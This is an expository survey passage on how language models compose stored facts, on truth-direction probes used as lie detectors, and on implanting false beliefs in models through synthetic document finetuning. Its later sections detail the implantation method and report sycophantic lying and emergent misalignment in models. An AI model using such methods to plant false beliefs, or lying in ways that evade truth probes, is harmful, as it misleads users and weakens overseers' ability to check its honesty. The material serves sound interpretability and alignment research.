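If unedited models rarely combine stored facts internally, an edited model's failure to do so is weak evidence about the edit. Researchers test whether models combine facts this way with latent two-hop questions, which a model has to answer without writing down the intermediate step.

The main difficulty is that a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut. A typical prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly say the United States only because that is a common answer, or because the country often appears in text about her. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in the training text (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting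 Shortcuts?*).

A stricter approach is to teach models invented facts, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. These successes are good evidence that the models really combined the facts, because no earlier text could have linked an invented fact to the answer. The failures resemble those of edited models, even though the facts were added by ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the weakness may therefore come from adding facts after the original training, whatever the technique.

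In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) look more closely at where the combination fails. They trained transformers on artificial text and asked two-hop questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. A standard transformer and a looped transformer each answered almost none of them, even though the looped transformer runs the same layers more than once and so has another chance to look up a fact.

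Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop as an ordinary token embedding, roughly as if the model had written the word. Two of the three versions answered the questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answer. When they trained such a model to predict every token, as real language models do, accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model could still recall both facts separately. A model can therefore store two facts and still fail to use one as the input to the other.

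*Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar weakness when the facts are in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of these others was born. Models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were at best about 50% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. When the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, every model was at least 99.1% accurate without the added text. The models didn't need to have stored any of these facts, so the difficulty lay in combining them.

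The largest commercial models do much better. One informal set of tests used questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which a certain person died. Guessing a common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, correctly answered 60% of them and 34% of three-hop questions. Gemini's scores were obtained by adding a string of numbers after each question, which gave the model more tokens to process before it had to answer. Without the numbers, its two-hop score was 46%. All the models tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

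In informal tests, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, answered a question that required a longer chain of facts. Testers instructed it to answer at once, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. The question went from Belgrade to the name of its airport and, in several more steps, to a chemical element. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Accuracy fell to 70% when the question identified Belgrade only as a capital on the Danube, and to 20% when it identified the Danube through Albert Einstein's birthplace. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30%, 0% and 0% on the same three versions.

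Astra's network is looped, so it may be able to retrieve one fact, return to the early layers and retrieve another. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. Either way, the near-total failures in *MQuAKE* come from older and much smaller models, and the same edits might spread further in a model that combines facts this well. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can also avoid much of the difficulty by splitting a two-hop question into two simpler ones.

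### From Dallas to Austin

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model combined two facts or recalled a memorized sentence. To find out, researchers can look for the intermediate step inside the network and change it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

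To study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers first built a replacement for its MLP layers out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer. One path ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The model also used a shortcut to the answer alongside these two steps.

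The replacement only approximates the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the path in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capital names in general, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers next replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer, since a memorized sentence about Dallas wouldn't explain why the answer changed to California's capital. When they inserted features for places that weren't US states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

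Lindsey and colleagues examine one prompt in detail, which they chose because the method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The experiment shows that a model can combine stored facts internally, but not how often it does. The same method would suit the France example. Researchers could replace "Paris" with "Marseille" inside the model while it processes the question about the capital. If the model then gave a coherent route to Marseille, the directions would depend on an intermediate step that identifies the capital.

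### One representation of France

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the J-space, a small set of activation patterns in Claude. Each pattern is linked to a word that it makes the model more likely to produce later. The researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts asking for France's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

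The result is good evidence that several lookups share a single representation of the country. If Claude had a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, changing one copy should have changed at most one answer. But the replacement changes which country the model looks up and does not change the link between France and Paris. To test whether that link is shared, researchers would have to change it and ask for both the capital and a route.

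The researchers also removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This suggests that combining facts depends on a shared channel that simple recall doesn't need.

Even information in this channel doesn't control everything the model does. When given a passage in Spanish, Claude named the language and gave Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it answered French and Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model had apparently encoded the language in more than one way, and different tasks used different versions.

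A model might likewise use a shared link between France and Paris to answer an unusual question about France's capital, but rely on a well-practiced phrase to complete a familiar sentence about it. Evidence that one pair of tasks shares a link therefore doesn't show whether another pair does.

### Facts that the model has but doesn't use

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models retrieve the facts they need at each step of a reasoning question. In some cases the models failed to use the relevant fact and took a shortcut to an answer. Strengthening factual recall improved the models' reasoning, and suppressing it made their reasoning worse. Asking the models to write out their steps increased recall.

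Their measure of recall relies on knowledge neurons. Niu and colleagues' results on grammar suggest that activity in these neurons may not always mean the model has retrieved a fact. The effects of strengthening and suppressing these neurons are harder to dismiss, because they show that the neurons contribute to the answers in some way.

In a smaller experiment, described in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) disabled the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were most active in recall. Accuracy on recall questions fell by 15%, while reasoning hardly changed. The reasoning tasks were language puzzles and questions such as which continent Paris is in, given that it is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. Both kinds of prompt supply the facts, so the model has little need to recall them. For that reason, and because it used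 only 60 prompts in total, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning about stored facts works without recall.

### When the prompt contradicts the stored fact

A model can also fail to use a stored fact because the prompt contradicts it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) put a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital, and measured how often GPT-2 and Pythia models answered "London" instead of "Warsaw". How often they did so depended strongly on how frequently the country and the false capital had appeared in the training text.

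Yu and colleagues then found that some attention heads raised the score of the memorized capital, while others raised the score of the city in the prompt. By scaling the output of a single head, they could make the models give the city in the prompt up to 88% of the time on examples they hadn't used to find the head. Both answers were therefore available inside the network, and a small change in their relative strength could decide which one the model produced.

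If a traveler's question claims that France has moved its capital to Marseille, and the model responds with a route to Marseille, the response shows only that the model can use a statement from the prompt in a new context.

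## Whether models represent statements as true or false

Hernandez and colleagues could often still read "London" from GPT-J's vector for England even after a prompt had stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo. This does not show whether the model represented the sentence about Oslo as false.

A probe might find the content "Paris" at the token "France", which shows only that the model associates the two. Or it might find a mark, somewhere in the activations, that the whole sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is true. Only such a mark bears on whether the model takes the sentence to be true, because a model can associate two things without one, much as it can link Sherlock Holmes to Baker Street. To look for a mark, researchers run a model on many true and false statements and search for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate.

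*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why a program trained only to predict text might develop a direction that separates true statements from false ones. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict how it continues. The paper reproduces the effect in a toy model, a one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this pattern. The model memorized individual facts within a few training steps, but its representations of true and false statements separated along a line only after longer training.

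### Supervised probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 6,084 statements about six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They recorded the activations at the end of each statement and trained a small neural network, or probe, to predict whether the statement was true. They always tested the probe on a topic excluded from its training, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic.

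In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger LLaMA model and an extra set of statements about capitals. Accuracy on the unseen topic ranged from 69% to 97%. It was highest for the statements about capitals, which overlapped with the statements about cities used in training.

### Contrast-consistent search

A supervised probe needs labels, so researchers can train it only on statements whose truth people already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

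For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations for both. The two recordings differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average of all "Yes" recordings from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

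L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a probe that gives every false text a probability of 1 and every true text a probability of 0 also has the lowest possible loss. Burns and colleagues therefore score a probe under both ways of reading its output and keep the better result, which means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

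Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect if the model's activations still distinguished right from wrong answers. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, though, so this evidence comes largely from UnifiedQA.

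### Difference-in-means probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and first looked for where a model might represent their truth. They gave LLaMA 2 models two labeled examples, this statement, and the words "This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

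Activations had a strong effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the period after it), and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The model could plausibly represent truth at the end of the statement, because it can't assess the statement before it is complete. Facts about a subject, by contrast, become readable at the subject's last token.

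Marks and Tegmark then computed a truth direction from these activations by simple subtraction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. The numbers in θ serve as the probe's coefficients. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear probe, looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. If some other feature overlaps with truth, it may tilt the direction to cancel that feature out. The difference in means doesn't have this problem.

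In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the probes were only detecting probable text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone doesn't explain the truth probes' success.

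Marks and Tegmark tested use by adding θ to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect by

effect = (D\* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over true statements (D⁺), false statements (D⁻), or false statements after the intervention (D\*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the intervention raises the second figure to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

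Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from statements about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding this direction to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an opposite effect of 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as accurately. The gap between the two methods' effects was much smaller in the largest model. In an older LLaMA model, Marks and Tegmark moved the average answer for true statements from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92%.

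In one control, a difference in means between likely and unlikely text, with no facts involved, unexpectedly had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. This may be because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always the more probable ones. The intervention therefore shows that the model uses something close to truth when it labels these statements, but the intervention separates truth from probability less well than the classification results do.

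### Negation and features that resemble truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their supervised probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe on the model's last layer was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a topic it had not been trained on, but only 40.8% accurate on their negations, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific facts to the training data, along with negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

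CCS did no better in the same model. Its probes reached a low loss but were between 50% and 57% accurate. In the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.968 and negated statements 0.035, although about half of each group was true. They had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula. Marks and Tegmark got good results from CCS with their own pairs of statements, so this failure isn't inevitable.

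Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a partial explanation for why probes have trouble with negation. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated statements. The probes in layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all of them, while those from the middle layers on did well. The early probes may detect something like a close association between Paris and France, which would lead them to label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

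Lennart Bürger and others had earlier found two directions, one that reverses when a statement is negated and a general one that doesn't, and proposed that models represent truth in the plane these directions span. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at layer 12, the layer Bürger had studied. The reversing direction dominated in earlier layers and the general one in later layers, so the plane may be a passing stage in the computation. But this can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because the three layers they probed (52, 56 and 60 of 60) were all late. They also used an older model and nonlinear probes.

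Better data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and on such statements many features coincide with truth. A probe might instead detect whether a sentence is commonly believed, easy to verify online, or written in the style of Wikipedia. One statement labeled true in Azaria and Mitchell's data was that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but at best debatable. A probe for common belief would score better on that item than a probe for truth.

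Training a probe without labels doesn't help. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P plus the probability that it is false or lacks P is 1, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be as consistent as a probe for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that CCS finds the most prominent difference left after removing the effect of "Yes" and "No", which may not be knowledge. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief either, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

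Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's belief. Suppose someone's uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. Reversing his tips yields excellent forecasts, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. The information a probe picks up might likewise play no part in what the model does. Interventions like those of Marks and Tegmark answer this worry well, at least for simple statements.

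### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes are often slightly more accurate than a model's own answers, and some researchers have concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined individual cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J where the probe and the model's answer disagreed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-J on three sets of questions.

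| | BoolQ (general yes-no questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

In many disagreements, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure. The probe did better in these cases mainly because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. In other cases, the probe did well on some questions and the model's answers did well on others, so combining them helped on SciQ. Cases that look like lying, with the probe confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own.

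On CREAK, GPT-2 XL's answers were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could change the results substantially. The comparison also favors the probe, which learns from many labeled examples while the model gets none. When they trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on BoolQ. A gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is therefore weak evidence that a model internally represents the truth when it outputs a wrong answer. However, these are small models from before 2022, and deception might be more common in models that are more capable of it.

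### How general truth directions are

Several later studies respond to Levinstein and Herrmann by training probes on more varied data or using better models. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports about 70% accuracy on kinds of task absent from the training data, which is well above chance but leaves many errors. It takes this result as a positive sign that one general boundary between true and false exists. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in only some models, mostly the more capable ones, and the difference between models was clearest for negation. In the models with consistent directions, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering.

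Poulis and colleagues are more skeptical, and conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can recall the relevant facts. For arithmetic, and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities, a truth direction appeared only in late layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction, and sometimes made it more general.

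*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also failed on the other kinds. Training a probe on all of these together produced a direction that worked on all of them. So a general direction exists, but a probe trained on narrow data will probably find a narrower one. Sycophantic lies were less separate from other falsehoods in models that had not yet been trained to be chatbots.

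### Truth directions in context

All of these probes were applied to statements more or less in isolation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before each statement. The probes generally gave a statement a higher probability after a premise that supported it, as they should. An example is "The children are wet" after "Four children are playing in some water". But when probes had been trained on statements without premises, their output often changed about as much after an unrelated premise, or even random characters, as after a relevant premise.

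Schouten and colleagues also moved the representation of a premise along the truth direction, toward false. The probability of statements that follow from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. The effect is modest, but it suggests that models use this direction to draw conclusions and not only to represent the result.

Context also changes the direction that separates true from false statements in a model's activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this direction as the difference between true and false activations, and compared it for the same statement with and without a relevant text before it. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and most similar in the middle layers, though never identical. They differed more when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

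Conversations produce the most dramatic changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied each possible answer in turn, recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and used these to fit a factuality direction. They then measured the margin, which is the factual answer's score along this direction minus the other answer's score, summed over many questions. A negative margin means the model overall represents the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

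When the user announced an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's margin for basic science questions became negative, meaning that it scored false answers above true ones. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore fitted a new direction on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the factual answer under both.

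Even this sturdier direction flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences. The researchers count "No" as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute, but the chakra conversation is less open to this objection.) The researchers took both conversations from elsewhere and replayed them as if Gemma had written them. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in gave similar results. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in one with 4 billion.

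### Changed belief, role-play or a misleading probe

If the conversation changed what the model believes, the change is short-lived, because the weights stay the same and the original scores return in a new conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also tested a scripted argument in which two copies of a model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. The scores swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Even if the model is convinced by each side while arguing it, this switching suggests that it doesn't have much of a belief on the matter.

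On opposite day, the simple probe seems to track only what fits the conversation. The sturdier probe's scores seem to follow what the current speaker would endorse, which is why Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the changes as role-play. If this probe merely tracked agreement with the preceding text, a story should affect its scores too, but a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun changed them very little. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, though still far less than the conversations did. The main experiments can't show whether the model uses the probe's direction, since Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations only after the answer was in place. In a separate experiment, pushing activations in the same direction before the answer could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

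Role-play differs from representing what someone else believes. If a story mentions that Anna thinks Lyon is the capital of France, a capable model can answer "Lyon" when asked what Anna would write in a quiz and "Paris" when asked for the capital. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and two co-authors that used short stories about characters with true or mistaken beliefs. Linear probes could detect both whether a statement was true from the main character's point of view and whether it was true in the story. A probe that marks "Lyon is the capital of France" as true may therefore be detecting Anna's view, and researchers have to rule this out before treating the result as evidence of the model's own view.

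*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a character changes which statements a model internally represents as true. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and probed it on claims now known to be false that the character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an invisible aether. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

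A prompt describing the character made the model adopt the identity every time but changed the truth scores only slightly. Training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the outdated claims by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended these claims 14% of the time. The role still had some effect, since the outdated claims scored higher than other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

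These results are hard to reconcile with the flips in Gemma. The two studies used different models and measures. Lampinen and colleagues asked about points that had just been argued in the conversation, while half of the historical claims concerned general knowledge of the period. A long conversation may also commit a model to a position more firmly than a description of a character does.

More intensive training had larger effects. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in character, the truth scores of the outdated claims rose by 0.12, and the model defended those claims 62% of the time. The largest shift was in models with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency toward harmful behavior that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples. In these models, the scores of false statements that deny or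 excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Across a wider range of false and true claims, the models stood by what they had said 56% of the time and reasoned from it 82% of the time. The comparison is rough because these claims differed from those used for the historical characters. Still, in these experiments, some kinds of training changed a model's truth scores and its willingness to defend a claim much more than instructions to play a part did.

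## How implanted facts compare with facts learned in training

Sturgeon and colleagues test whether a model defends a claim and reasons from it. They took these tests from *Believe It or Not*, a study by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) of false facts that researchers implant on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues examined how closely an implanted fact resembles one learned in ordinary training, and they call this resemblance belief depth. A model uses a deeply implanted fact even in distantly related tasks, and maintains it under self-scrutiny and direct challenge. Linear probes for truth also give similar results for the implanted fact and for genuine knowledge.

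Their main model was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, and grouped them by how plausible they were to begin with. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
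| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |

The false baking advice departs from the usual cake temperature of about 350°F and recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues class it as egregious because it contradicts basic knowledge, which makes it one of the harder claims to implant.

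### Synthetic document finetuning

The most effective method was synthetic document finetuning, which Rowan Wang and six co-authors had described in April 2025. It starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. For the cake claim, these would include reasons for the high temperature and some of its consequences.

A language model then proposes document types, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and specific ideas for each. It writes the documents and revises them to remove contradictions and vague passages. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, about 20 million tokens in total, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

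The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on the combined text in the same way it was originally trained. Every synthetic document began with a fixed marker that the model could see but wasn't trained to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The marker lets the model learn the claim while learning to raise the subject only when the marker is present.

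Documents worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with the original description. A realistic appearance and citations of credible institutions mattered much less. In one experiment, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The warning weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

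Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and weight edits, which both take less compute. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim and kept the most effective one. For the weight edits, which they call mechanistic editing, they broke each description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to edit them one by one, for example changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

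### Distant consequences

The researchers tested generalization by asking questions that depend on the implanted claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and asked it about safety rules for hot equipment in commercial bakeries. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of plausible assumptions.

One of these, Slocum and colleagues' main illustration, concerns a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Baking temperature affects the budget because it affects how long ovens last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bakery has four ovens costing $20,000 each. If they last ten years at 350°F but only eight at 450°F, the yearly cost of replacing them rises from $8,000 to $10,000. The finetuned model used the higher temperature in its reasoning, although temperature was not part of the question.

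Another language model classified each response as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. Prompting and synthetic documents both produced high rates of agreement with the implanted claims, though the rates were lower for egregious claims in practical tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly answered as they had before the edit. The results for events after the cutoff are less informative, because many of the false versions were already more plausible to the original model than the true ones.

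The models were finetuned only on English documents, but their answers matched the implanted claims as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. This is good evidence that the claims were not tied to particular phrases, since the wording in those languages shared almost nothing with the training text.

### Scrutiny and argument

Prompting did about as well as synthetic documents until the researchers challenged the models on the implanted claims. In one test, they told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text containing the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with it. In a third, Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

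The Kansas claim is an example. Voters rejected the amendment in August 2022, but the finetuned model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48% when told to question its training. The prompted model went back to saying it had failed. When asked to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, it also gave the real result, with 59% of voters against. Prompting had changed how the model answered but left its original knowledge easy to recover.

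Training on synthetic documents was less successful at implanting egregious claims. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text about it. Agreement with egregious claims was also low when the researchers showed models the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely.

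Longer reasoning did little to weaken the models' acceptance of the claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of them, including the cake advice, in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. They encouraged it to look for contradictions and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens. In one response about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models switched positions during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The models may hold the implanted claims firmly, or they may only have had little training in questioning what they take to be true.

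Evidence changed the finetuned models' answers more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the models often stopped asserting the implanted claim. But a search result supporting the false claim changed the original model's answers by a similar amount, so this test partly measures how readily models defer to a confident source.

### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to questions unrelated to the implanted claims. They counted an implantation as successful when the probe labeled the new claim true and the original fact false. For the claim about cakes, the probe had to label "450°F" true and "350°F" false. Both prompting and synthetic documents usually passed this test, except with the most egregious claims.

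Prompted models easily stopped asserting the implanted claims under scrutiny, so passing an ordinary truth probe is weak evidence of belief. The probe's result may reflect what the conversation so far supports, as it seems to have done in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Adding the instruction to question what the model had been taught reduced the probe's agreement with the implanted claims more when they were implanted by prompting than by synthetic documents.

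They also tried to find a direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from everything else the model treated as true. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Including true implanted claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

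These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They mistook only the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it for genuine knowledge. A claim as implausible as the cake advice can therefore affect a model's estimates on distantly related questions, and persist through a long chain of reasoning, while still being detectable in the model's activations.

That trace need not mean that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal or unusual a statement sounded. A probe could in principle separate two statements that the model accepts equally, just because the documents that taught one of them used more of these words.

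*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) offers some independent support. Sutradhar and Roger trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of 25 false claims, using 10,000 documents per claim. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words those activations make more likely later, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. These words appeared much less strongly when a copy processed the claim it had been trained on than when it processed a false claim it hadn't been trained on. The training therefore changed how the model processed the implanted claim without making it accept falsehoods in general.

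### What paraphrase scores miss

Weight edits usually score well on paraphrases of the edited sentence, but *Believe It or Not* shows that tests this direct can miss differences between models. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of on varied documents. These models did about as well on direct questions as models trained on the varied documents, but worse on questions about distant consequences.

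Variety in the documents seems to matter because each type requires the model to use the claim differently, while paraphrases mostly give it more ways of saying the same thing. For example, a recipe, an oven manual and a history of baking all depend on the temperature for different purposes.

The size of the weight change doesn't seem to explain why synthetic documents do better than AlphaEdit. Slocum and colleagues could still implant claims firmly when they restricted training to rank-one changes, though it took ten passes through the documents. ROME also makes rank-one changes, but theirs were usually spread over many matrices. AlphaEdit did not improve consistently when they gave it many more versions of each sentence to edit.

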